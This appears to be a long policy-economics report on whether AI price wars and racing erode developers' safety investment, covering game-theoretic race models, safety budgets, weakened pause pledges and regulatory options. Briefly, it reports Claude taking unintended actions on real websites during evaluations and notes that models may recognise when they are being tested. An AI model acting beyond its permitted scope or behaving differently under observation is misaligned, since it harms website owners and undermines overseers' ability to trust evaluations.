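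That threat is weaker when developers can hide their progress. If a rival sees a new model only six months after its developer has built it, a developer that secretly switches to top speed gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before the rival can react. The longer the lag, the more tempting it is to speed up secretly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing independent evaluators inside companies so that rivals learn of progress sooner.

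Faster safety research also makes restraint easier, because developers give up less growth by slowing to match it. If safety advanced at 80% of top speed, the two limits in the example would fall to 2% and 8%. But safety knowledge in this model advances by itself, at no cost to the developers, so the model can't be used to test whether richer developers would pay to speed it up.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, changing all profits by the same percentage doesn't affect either developer's choices. If a price war halves what a developer would earn at every level of capability, it halves the payoffs from both racing and restraint. They also assume that development costs nothing, so a developer can't run out of money.

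Developers' incentive to race depends on how fast profits rise as models improve. A price war that hits only older models strengthens that incentive, because it widens the profit gap between old and new models. If competition instead passes most of the gains from better models on to customers, developers gain little by all racing. In the example, if a rival's progress lowered profits at a rate of 38% instead of 30%, restraint could be stable at a risk as low as 1% a year.

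### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering behind machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any developer wipes out the profits of all three.

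Racing developers finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a shared rule that maximizes their joint profits, the takeoff takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

These figures describe an imagined scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs, taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that share. The 69 months are a result that depends on these inputs. The common rule is also extreme, since it leaves only 0.06% of computing power for capability research. If a rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

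The model's logic is more informative than its figures. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces cumulative danger by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much they prefer earlier profits. κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. With Gan's numbers:

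3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 50% = 8.25%

Under the common rule, waiting a month is worthwhile if it reduces the danger by as little as 0.25%. Racing developers require a larger reduction for two reasons. Each considers only its own share of the losses it might cause, which triples the first term. Each also hopes to take the prize from the others, which adds the second term.

The share of the gap between 75% and 6% that the contest explains depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If each developer first had to take full account of the danger it creates, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then close the remaining 39% of the gap. The two shares average 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, they would average 44%.

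One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three developers slows to the pace the rule would require, the other two reduce their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one a common rule would bring. Each of the other two can still cause a catastrophe, and each now has a better chance of winning the prize. For a similar reason, safety audits that leave developers free to choose their speed, as the White House Accord does, don't slow the race in this model.

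Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, because in their model a convincing promise to slow down leads competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, a small step back has this effect only if the prize is more than three times what each developer keeps when it loses, in a race of three developers, or more than eight times in a race of four. Otherwise, the rivals speed up. The case for being the first to make a safety pledge is therefore weaker in a crowded market.

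More safety research reduces risk less than it otherwise would, because developers respond by racing faster. If all three developers in Gan's model raised safety research from 5% of their computing power to 25%, they would put the rest into capability research and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if they also followed a common rule on speed. No real developer could leave customers with nothing for long, but Gan's developers can because the model doesn't count sales to customers towards their profits.

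### How a price war could change the race

The developers in these four models don't compete on price for customers. Tsoy's model does include customers and prices, but it has no prize for being first.

Gan's formula still gives a hint of what price competition might do. It depends on the size of the prize relative to what each developer keeps whether or not it wins. Gan's calculations with different prize shares imply the following:

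| Change | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Prize falls to a third | 8% | 49% |
| What each developer keeps anyway falls to a third | 95% | 81% |
| Both fall to a third | 50% | 75% |

A price war could therefore slow the race or speed it up. If developers expect fierce price competition even after someone wins, the prize is smaller and they have less reason to hurry. But if price competition ruins their ordinary business without shrinking the prize, winning matters more.

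The 2026 market looks more like the second case, since the price war has cut prices more for routine work than for the most capable models. This may be the worst combination for safety, because developers earn less from ordinary sales and have more reason to race. But rivals soon catch up, so the reward for being first may be small unless the leader can use its AI to extend its lead.

A price war could also slow the race by driving a developer out of the market. In Gan's model, going from three developers to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. The survivors might then raise their prices. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the extra money could improve safety if few enough firms were left.

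A model that combined racing with price competition would have to include the source of the prize. Customers would choose between AI systems by price and ability, and the prize would depend on how long a leader could charge more than its rivals. Developers' budgets would come from sales and from investors who hope for a share of the prize. Low margins would then do the most damage when investors lost confidence in the prize, because developers would lose both sources of money at once. Developers would also have less reason to race at that point.

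Such a model would also need penalties for disaster that don't shrink when a developer's profits do. In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a disaster costs a developer only its future earnings, so a poorer developer has less to lose. Choi and colleagues' model has a fixed penalty, so lower profits make an early release less attractive. Whether a price war makes developers more reckless may therefore depend on whether they expect to pay for the harm they cause, and whether they would have the money.

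Some remedies for racing would make a price squeeze worse. In Gan's model, developers that published all their findings immediately would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. Real open releases come late and leave out some research, and foreign rivals can use them. Open releases also push prices towards cost, so a government that relied on openness to slow the race might have to find another way to pay for safety research.

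## What developers spend on safety and what they have cut

No frontier developer publishes its safety budget, so outsiders estimate it from staff lists, research papers and the time developers allow for testing, which leave out much of the spending. Broken and weakened promises are easier to trace, and their dates give some idea of whether price competition or racing caused them.

### What developers disclose

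The fullest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index grades nine developers on 37 indicators. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts assigned the grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (the name Zhipu uses abroad) also answered the institute's survey.

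| Developer | Technical safety staff | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Support for outside researchers | Grade and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Teams named, no number | 46 | Fellowships, small usage credits | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Teams named, no number | 28 | $7.5 million to one fund, small usage credits | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | No number | 40 | $5–15 million a year | C (2.01) |
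| Meta | Teams named, no number | 9 | None found | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | 10 or more | 0 | None found | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba | No number | 4 | None found | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | No number | 0 | None found | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No number | 0 | None found | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No number | 0 | None found | F (0.33) |

Only Z.ai gave a staff number, and its team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing the model's safeguards. Only rough guesses exist for the other companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Any such count depends on whom it includes, since an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may also be improving the product.

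The paper count covers only research relevant to extreme risks, so it mostly reflects work on safety for outsiders. It shows no clear decline at the three leading developers. Anthropic published 20 such papers in 2025 and eight in the first five months of 2026. Over the same periods, OpenAI published nine and five, and Google DeepMind nine and seven. But the number of papers is a poor measure of spending, since one paper may take two people a month and another twenty people a year. The institute also took over the list from another researcher in mid-2025, so small changes may be due to the change in who was counting.

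No developer discloses how much of its computing power goes to safety. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. About half of OpenAI's computing that year went to research and training, including safety research, and the rest to serving customers. The 5% in Gan's model of an AI race is an assumption, and nobody outside the companies can say whether it is too high or too low.

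Information on testing time is almost as scarce. The institute asked for the longest continuous period any outside evaluator had to test a model before release. Two developers answered, and both reported two to three weeks. Because that is the maximum, other evaluators may well have had only days, as some told Axios. OpenAI also disclosed that outsiders finished their tests only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Those tests came too late to prevent harm from that early use.

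Grants to outside researchers are the best-documented spending, but they are small. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute created. OpenAI earned that much in under two hours in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer researchers usage credits, usually worth up to $1,000.

A much larger sum may come from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with protection against AI risks as a core focus. This is the first part of a $25 billion commitment that also covers health research. The foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI, so a price war that reduced OpenAI's value would leave the foundation less money for this work.

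The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a framework for managing severe risks. The institute's index lists none for Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral. A framework costs little to write, so it is evidence of safety investment only if the developer carries it out.

### How much a developer could save

Suppose OpenAI spent 5% of its revenue on safety. In the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $10.0 billion, that would have been:

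5% × $10.0 billion = $0.5 billion

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss that quarter was $10.9 billion, so the safety budget would have been 4.6% of the loss. Without it, OpenAI would still have lost $10.4 billion. Investors willing to cover that loss would probably also cover the roughly $0.5 billion for safety. Budget pressure is therefore less likely to reduce safety spending at OpenAI for now, although a company that needs to save money often cuts many small items at once.

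The temptation to cut safety spending may be greater at a company close to breaking even. For Anthropic, a safety budget of 5% of third-quarter revenue would have been $0.85 billion, about a third of its adjusted operating profit of about $2.6 billion. Cutting that budget would noticeably raise the profit Anthropic reports to its new shareholders.

Salaries would probably use up only a small part of such a budget. If 300 safety researchers cost $1 million each, they would cost $300 million a year, or about three days of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. Computing power is more expensive. Five percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 85,000 H100 chips. If each cost $2 an hour to rent, a year's use would cost:

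85,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 = $1.5 billion

Time may be the most expensive input to safety work. OpenAI's revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters. If it was growing steadily, delaying all of that growth by a month would have cut third-quarter revenue by about $1.1 billion, more than twice the imagined safety budget. This is an upper limit, since some of the growth did not depend on new models. Still, it suggests that a developer gains more by shortening its tests than by dismissing the people who run them.

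Safeguards that run on every request reduce a developer's gross margin because they add to the cost of serving the model. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that an early version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. For a developer that charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 on serving them, this would add $0.95 to the cost and lower the gross margin from 60% to about 51%. If a price war had already cut the price to $8, the margin would fall from 50% to 38%.

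In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer version of the safeguard added only about 1% to the computing required. Research that reduces this overhead protects safety in a price war, because a developer saves almost nothing by switching the safeguard off.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

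In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never came close to providing the promised share.

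Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk quickly, because the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips that year. A fifth of that, about 21,000 chips, was 5% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024 and just over 1% a year later.

If Fortune's sources were right, this is the clearest known case of a developer withholding safety investment. The situation Leike described resembles the multitasking problem, since product and safety teams were competing for the same scarce chips. A developer with wide margins would also have had to choose how to divide those chips between the teams.

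### Shorter tests and late reports

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI launched the model one day before Google's annual developer conference. The company said it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. GPT-4 was tested for six months before its 2023 release. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient.

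OpenAI's reply could be partly true, because a well-automated test can do in a day what used to take a week. But some problems take time to find. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were found only after two months.

Safety reports also came late in 2025:

- **Google** released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a report on its safety about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model.
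- **OpenAI** released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
- **xAI** released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August.

A late report keeps customers and outside researchers from checking the developer's tests before they use the model, though it does not prove that the developer tested late or badly. Writing a report costs very little, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain the delay, and haste is a more plausible reason.

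### Promises to pause

Several developers once promised to stop if a model became more dangerous than they could safely handle. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have all weakened or dropped such promises.

OpenAI's original framework allowed it to release only models whose risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 it added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It still promises to halt development of any model that reaches the framework's highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

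In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind said it would put development or release on hold if its safeguards were not ready. In the second, it said only that it might do so, and the two latest versions contain no such promise. Meta's first framework required it to stop developing a model at the most serious risk level, but the current one lets it continue with safeguards.

Anthropic's retreat attracted the most attention because the company had made safety central to its reputation. In 2023 it promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. It dropped this promise in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

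Anthropic now promises to delay a dangerous model only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead over its rivals. It also divides its safety measures into those it plans to take regardless of what others do and a stricter set it recommends for the whole industry. It commits to the stricter set only when it is confident that its rivals are following it too.

The new policy also adds requirements that Anthropic publish a list of safety goals, grade itself against them, and publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, in some cases with an outside review. Anthropic has revised the policy three more times since February, but in July the institute was still urging it to restore the promise to pause.

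Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest measures were very hard for one company to take alone. For example, the research organization RAND considers protection against the most capable state hackers currently impossible and expects it to require help from national security agencies.

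Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. Gan's model gives some reason to doubt the argument, because in the model one developer's restraint still reduces risk, though by much less than a common rule would. But the model leaves out the safety research that a developer might have to give up if it fell behind.

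These changes are retreats from promises, and none proves that a developer spent less on safety. Anthropic may have spent more after February, since it took on the new reports. The missing computing power and the shorter tests at OpenAI are more direct evidence, but the public accounts of them come largely from anonymous staff and former employees.

### When developers accepted a cost

Developers have also made safety choices that weakened their products or slowed their work. To limit misuse, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

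This case counts against the claim that price competition always erodes safety for people who aren't a developer's customers. Moonshot helped push prices down by charging little, and most of the people it protects are not its customers. Anyone can download its models and remove their safeguards, so limiting what a model learns is one of the few precautions that might still work after release.

The sacrifice was modest, however, because most customers don't buy a model for hacking, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored far above its predecessor's 33% on the test. It therefore gives attackers more help than its predecessor, though less than it could have.

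In the same month, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. It responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This protects the owners of those websites, but it probably makes some tests slower or less realistic, and tests on a simulated internet may miss behaviour that appears only on the real one.

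Anthropic had also given up revenue in February 2026, when it lost the Pentagon contract over its limits on military use. It changed its pause policy in the same week, so a developer can keep one kind of safety commitment while weakening another.

Several developers also added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. Anthropic, one of these developers, wrote in its February announcement that it had been able to introduce the safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. It was less confident about the stricter measures more capable models would need.

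Developers adopted some costly restrictions because the US government requested or required them. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked for time to assess it. The government also made Anthropic restrict access to Fable 5. These cases show what governments can impose, but they are not evidence of how much safety a developer would choose in a competitive market.

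### The reasons people gave

| Date | Event | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI tests GPT-4o in one week | Launch date, according to staff |
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves the team it had promised a fifth of its computing power | Priority for products, according to a departing leader |
| March to August 2025 | Google, OpenAI and xAI publish safety reports late or not at all | Google: experimental release. OpenAI: not a frontier model |
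| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards | A rival might release a risky system |
| April 2025 | Press reports that OpenAI has cut testing to days | Competition, according to people familiar with the tests. OpenAI: greater efficiency |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Unclear thresholds, politics, measures too hard to take alone |
| October 2026 | Moonshot removes cyberattack material from training | Limiting misuse |
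| October 2026 | Anthropic suspends internet access in evaluations | Unintended actions on real websites |

The most common explanation for the retreats is competition over speed, either because a developer wanted to release a model sooner or because it feared that a rival would not show the same restraint. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* also describes companies loosening safeguards in a race to be first. Political explanations appear mainly in Anthropic's case, and nobody in this record blamed thin margins.

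But a company has good reason not to admit that it cut safety to save money, and when companies mention competition in general terms, that could include competition on price. Anthropic, for example, told Business Insider that its policy change reflected "heightened competition" (quoted in Firstpost).

Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, comes closest to describing a price squeeze. She writes that developers preparing to list their shares must justify enormous valuations and earn a return on their spending, which requires keeping customers from switching to open-weight models that may be cheaper to run. Low prices could plausibly put pressure on safety in this way, but she does not link that pressure to any particular cut.

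### Did retreats follow price cuts?

The price war of summer 2026 cannot explain the retreats known so far, because every retreat in the table came before it. In the two entries from after the price war, developers accepted a cost.

The timing of earlier falls in prices and margins fits the claim in only some cases. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% in June 2025, two months after it added the clause about competitors. Anthropic, however, cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds in November 2025, three months before it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI's gross margin also reportedly fell between 2024 and 2025, the years in which it shortened its tests.

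Neither developer was short of cash when it changed its promises. OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round about two weeks before it published its clause, and Anthropic raised $30 billion twelve days before its new policy took effect. This is fairly strong evidence against the budget channel in these two cases. It is less informative about the incentive channel, which can operate in a company with plenty of money.

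The timing of the cuts fits a race to release models somewhat better than it fits pressure on margins. OpenAI finished its hurried tests of GPT-4o just before a major Google event, and its 2025 clause depends explicitly on what rivals release. But leading developers now release models so often that almost any shortened test will fall close to a rival's launch.

Prices have a similar problem. The price of a given level of capability has fallen every year since 2023, so nearly every retreat follows some price cut. Suppose that half of all months came soon after a price cut and that retreats happened at random. Four retreats would then all fall in such months one time in 16:

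0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

Even if each of the four weakened promises had coincided with a price cut, that would therefore be weak evidence. Developers also copy each other, so the four changes are not independent, which weakens the evidence further.

It may also be too early to see the price war's effects. The Medicare cuts of the late 1990s took years to show up in hospitals' death rates. The institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, before most of the year's price cuts, so its next edition will be the first that could show an effect.

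### Are richer developers safer?

Developers with rich parent companies get no better grades in the index than the others, although they should if thin finances were the main threat to safety. Four of the nine developers clearly have a rich parent: Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026. Those four average 1.21, and the other five average 1.32.

Meta earns large profits from advertising and could easily pay for more safety research, yet it has published far fewer safety papers than Anthropic or OpenAI and got a D+. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition published after SpaceX bought it. Its failure to answer the survey may explain part of the drop, but reviewers also criticized it for serious harms, including the mass production of sexual images of children.

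Money may still help developers that want to be safe. Among the five without a rich parent company, Anthropic and OpenAI have raised by far the most and have the highest scores. But they also lead in capability, face closer public attention and employ many people who joined because they worried about AI risk. Any of these could explain their scores.

The grades are an uncertain measure of safety. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish a developer that does little from one that discloses little. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute's reviewers include prominent critics of the industry. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. A criminal who downloads a model will not add those controls, so this defence is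 stronger for safety for buyers than for safety for outsiders.

Nine developers are also too few for a firm conclusion. Leaving out xAI alone raises the average for developers with rich parent companies to 1.40 and puts them ahead. With nine data points, the correlation between wealth and safety would have to be very strong, about 0.67, to pass the usual test for ruling out chance, so this comparison could easily miss a moderate effect of money on safety.

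The hospital studies covered hundreds of hospitals and counted deaths the same way at each. There are few frontier developers, but researchers could learn more from each one if it published every quarter how many staff and how much computing power it devotes to safety. They could then check whether a developer's safety investment fell after its margins shrank, as Wu and Shen did for nurse staffing after the Medicare cuts.

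## Rules that could change the outcome

The second half of premise 4 is that the law doesn't maintain safety. Buyers mainly reward safety that protects them, so the safety of outsiders depends largely on legal rules. Hospitals in a fixed-price regime have two protections that AI developers mostly lack: rivals can't drive down what a hospital earns per patient, and inspectors can penalize it for faults that patients never notice.

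### What the law requires in December 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, secure them against attackers, reduce any severe risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. The duties apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, including Chinese developers.

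California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them for breaking it. But developers write their own frameworks and can weaken them if they publish their reasons. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: safeguards during training and use, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

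The companies have since agreed on dates, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold the first board review by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

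| Rule | What developers must spend on | What they must report | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, reducing severe risks, security | Technical details, serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Whatever their own framework promises | The framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
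| White House Accord | Safety team, auditor, internal controls | Plans for the controls, findings to the board | None |

None of these rules sets a minimum budget, so a developer could meet the Accord's first deadline with a very small team. SB 53's maximum fine is about what OpenAI took in every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A European fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.2 billion at OpenAI's third-quarter rate of $40 billion a year. That is less than the $2 billion a year OpenAI would save by abandoning a safety budget of 5% of revenue. But the Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

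Premise 4 is therefore still largely true of American law on safety spending, but it is no longer true of American law on disclosure. In Europe, much depends on how strictly the Commission enforces duties that leave developers room for judgment.

### Seven instruments

Governments could go further in several ways, each of which acts on a different part of the argument.

| Instrument | What it changes | Closest evidence |
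|---|---|---|
| Price regulation | Margin | English hospitals, American air fares before 1978 |
| Safety floor | The least safety a developer may provide | Nurse staffing rules, nuclear inspection |
| Audits and disclosure | Quality elasticity | Hospital inspections, pollution audits in India |
| Liability | Who pays for harm to outsiders | Medical malpractice law |
| Subsidies | The cost of safety work | Grants to Californian hospitals |
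| Fewer competitors | Price elasticity, margin and racing | Hospital mergers |
| Agreements among rivals | Racing, the cost of safety work, possibly prices | A ban on competitive bidding by engineers |

### Price regulation

A fixed price would stop rivals from driving down what a developer earns on each customer. In most studies of heart-attack care in England, competition under fixed prices was associated with fewer deaths. But a fixed price would not reward safety measures that attract no customers.

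Developers would probably spend the protected profit on whatever attracts customers. American airlines did this when a federal board controlled their fares, before 1978. They competed by offering more frequent flights and better meals, and their planes often flew little more than half full. AI developers could likewise offer faster models, or free extra usage that amounts to a hidden price cut.

A regulator would also struggle to define what it was pricing. A hip replacement changes little from year to year, but developers release new AI models every few weeks, and a million tokens from one model may do as much work as five million from another. The regulator also could not easily enforce a price on open-weight models that customers run on their own computers.

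### A safety floor

A safety floor stops developers from competing by being less safe but leaves them free to cut prices. Suppose two developers each pay $4 to serve a million tokens, and a safeguard adds $0.40. Without a floor, one of them can drop the safeguard and charge $4.10, and the other can match that price only by dropping the safeguard too or selling at a loss. If the law requires the safeguard, both pay $4.40. A price war can still push the price down to $4.40 and wipe out their profits, but neither can go lower by cutting safety.

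A minimum safety standard works even if customers don't care about the safeguards it requires, so it is better suited than price regulation to protecting people who aren't customers. It also helps against racing if it includes a minimum testing period, because that delays every developer.

Hospital evidence suggests that a minimum requirement reliably raises whatever it specifies, but may not improve safety. In 2004, California began requiring a minimum number of nurses per patient. Andrew Cook, Martin Gaynor and colleagues found in 2012 that hospitals below the minimum hired more nurses, but their patients did not become measurably safer. After the Australian state of Queensland introduced similar ratios in 2016, Matthew McHugh and colleagues found that death rates fell at the 27 hospitals covered and did not fall significantly at 28 others. AI developers could likewise meet a rule requiring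 a certain number of safety staff or tests and still fail to prevent harm.

A floor also costs small developers proportionally more, because much safety work is a fixed cost. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year:

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $68 billion (Anthropic's third-quarter rate) | 0.07% |
| $500 million | 10% |
| $100 million | 50% |

Large developers might therefore welcome a strict minimum standard that keeps rivals out. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2026) raised a related concern, telling the US antitrust agencies that unclear or burdensome rules can make small firms abandon even lawful activity. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) makes a similar case on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. He asks New York City to consider whether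 it needs its own AI rules when New York State has already enacted the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models.

Exempting small companies would help them, and SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But a small company can release a dangerous model. It would be safer to base the duties on what a model can do and have a public body pay for small developers' tests. The EU relies mainly on the amount of computing power used in training, which is easier to measure than ability but can miss a capable model trained efficiently.

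The floor must also cover the cheapest sellers. No Chinese developer signed the Accord, so DeepSeek and Moonshot can undercut the signatories without taking on its costs.

### Audits and disclosure

Audits can make demand more responsive to safety by letting customers compare models. They also give regulators the evidence to enforce a minimum safety standard, which matters more for safety that protects people other than the customer, since few buyers reward that kind of safety.

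A developer could assign more people to monitoring during an audit than at other times. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena found signs of a similar effect in a 2017 paper on unannounced inspections at almost 2,000 American hospitals. Among Medicare patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the weeks before and after. The difference is small, but it suggests that staff took more care while inspectors were watching. Giving auditors continuous access to records of real use would reduce this problem, as well as the problem of models that recognize when they are being tested.

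Who pays the auditor matters too. In Gujarat, in western India, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Pollution harms outsiders, as AI misuse does. Better audits helped because a regulator could punish offenders.

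Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, as the factories did. A shared fund that assigned auditors would remove much of the resulting conflict of interest at little extra cost.

### Liability

Liability most directly addresses harm to third parties. If courts made a developer pay when criminals misused its model, preventing misuse would save it money even if no customer noticed.

Medical malpractice law provides some evidence that liability encourages safety. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found in a 2022 study that preventable complications gradually became more common in hospitals after five American states limited the damages patients could claim. But Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber's 2019 study suggests that some of the care doctors provide for fear of lawsuits is wasted. Active-duty soldiers can't sue military hospitals, and the care they received there was about 5%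 less intensive, with no detectable harm to their health.

Bankruptcy limits what a developer can pay for a catastrophe, which weakens liability as a deterrent. If the damage were $1 trillion and the company had $100 billion, it would bear only a tenth of the cost. If a price war halved its wealth, it would bear only a twentieth, so liability would deter it less just as budgets tightened. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized accidents, but no private insurer could cover a loss of $1 trillion. Liability also fails when nobody can trace the harm to a model.

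### Subsidies for safety work

A subsidy for safety counteracts the budget channel, but a developer can accept the public money and cut its own safety spending by the same amount. If it had planned to spend $50 million on safety and receives a $20 million grant, it can spend $30 million of its own money and put the other $20 million toward a faster model.

In 1990, California began paying extra to hospitals that treated many poor patients. Mark Duggan found in a 2000 study that private hospitals largely added the money to their financial assets instead of improving care, while local governments cut their own support for public hospitals. Katherine Baicker and Douglas Staiger later studied similar payments across the country and found that patient deaths fell where public hospitals were able to keep the money.

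A matching grant is harder to divert if the government pays only for safety spending above the developer's previous year's total. Governments can also pay outside researchers directly, though the researchers still need the developer's permission to study unreleased models.

### Fewer competitors

With fewer developers, customers would have fewer alternatives, so price elasticity would fall and margins would probably rise. In two of the racing models, the risk of disaster is also lower when fewer developers compete. A government could reduce the number of developers by approving mergers or licensing only a few.

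Hospital mergers give little reason to expect that developers would spend the extra profit on safety. In a 2020 study, Nancy Beaulieu and colleagues followed 246 American hospitals after new owners bought them. Patients rated their care slightly worse, and deaths and readmissions did not change significantly. With fewer developers to choose from, customers would also have less power to punish them for unreliable models.

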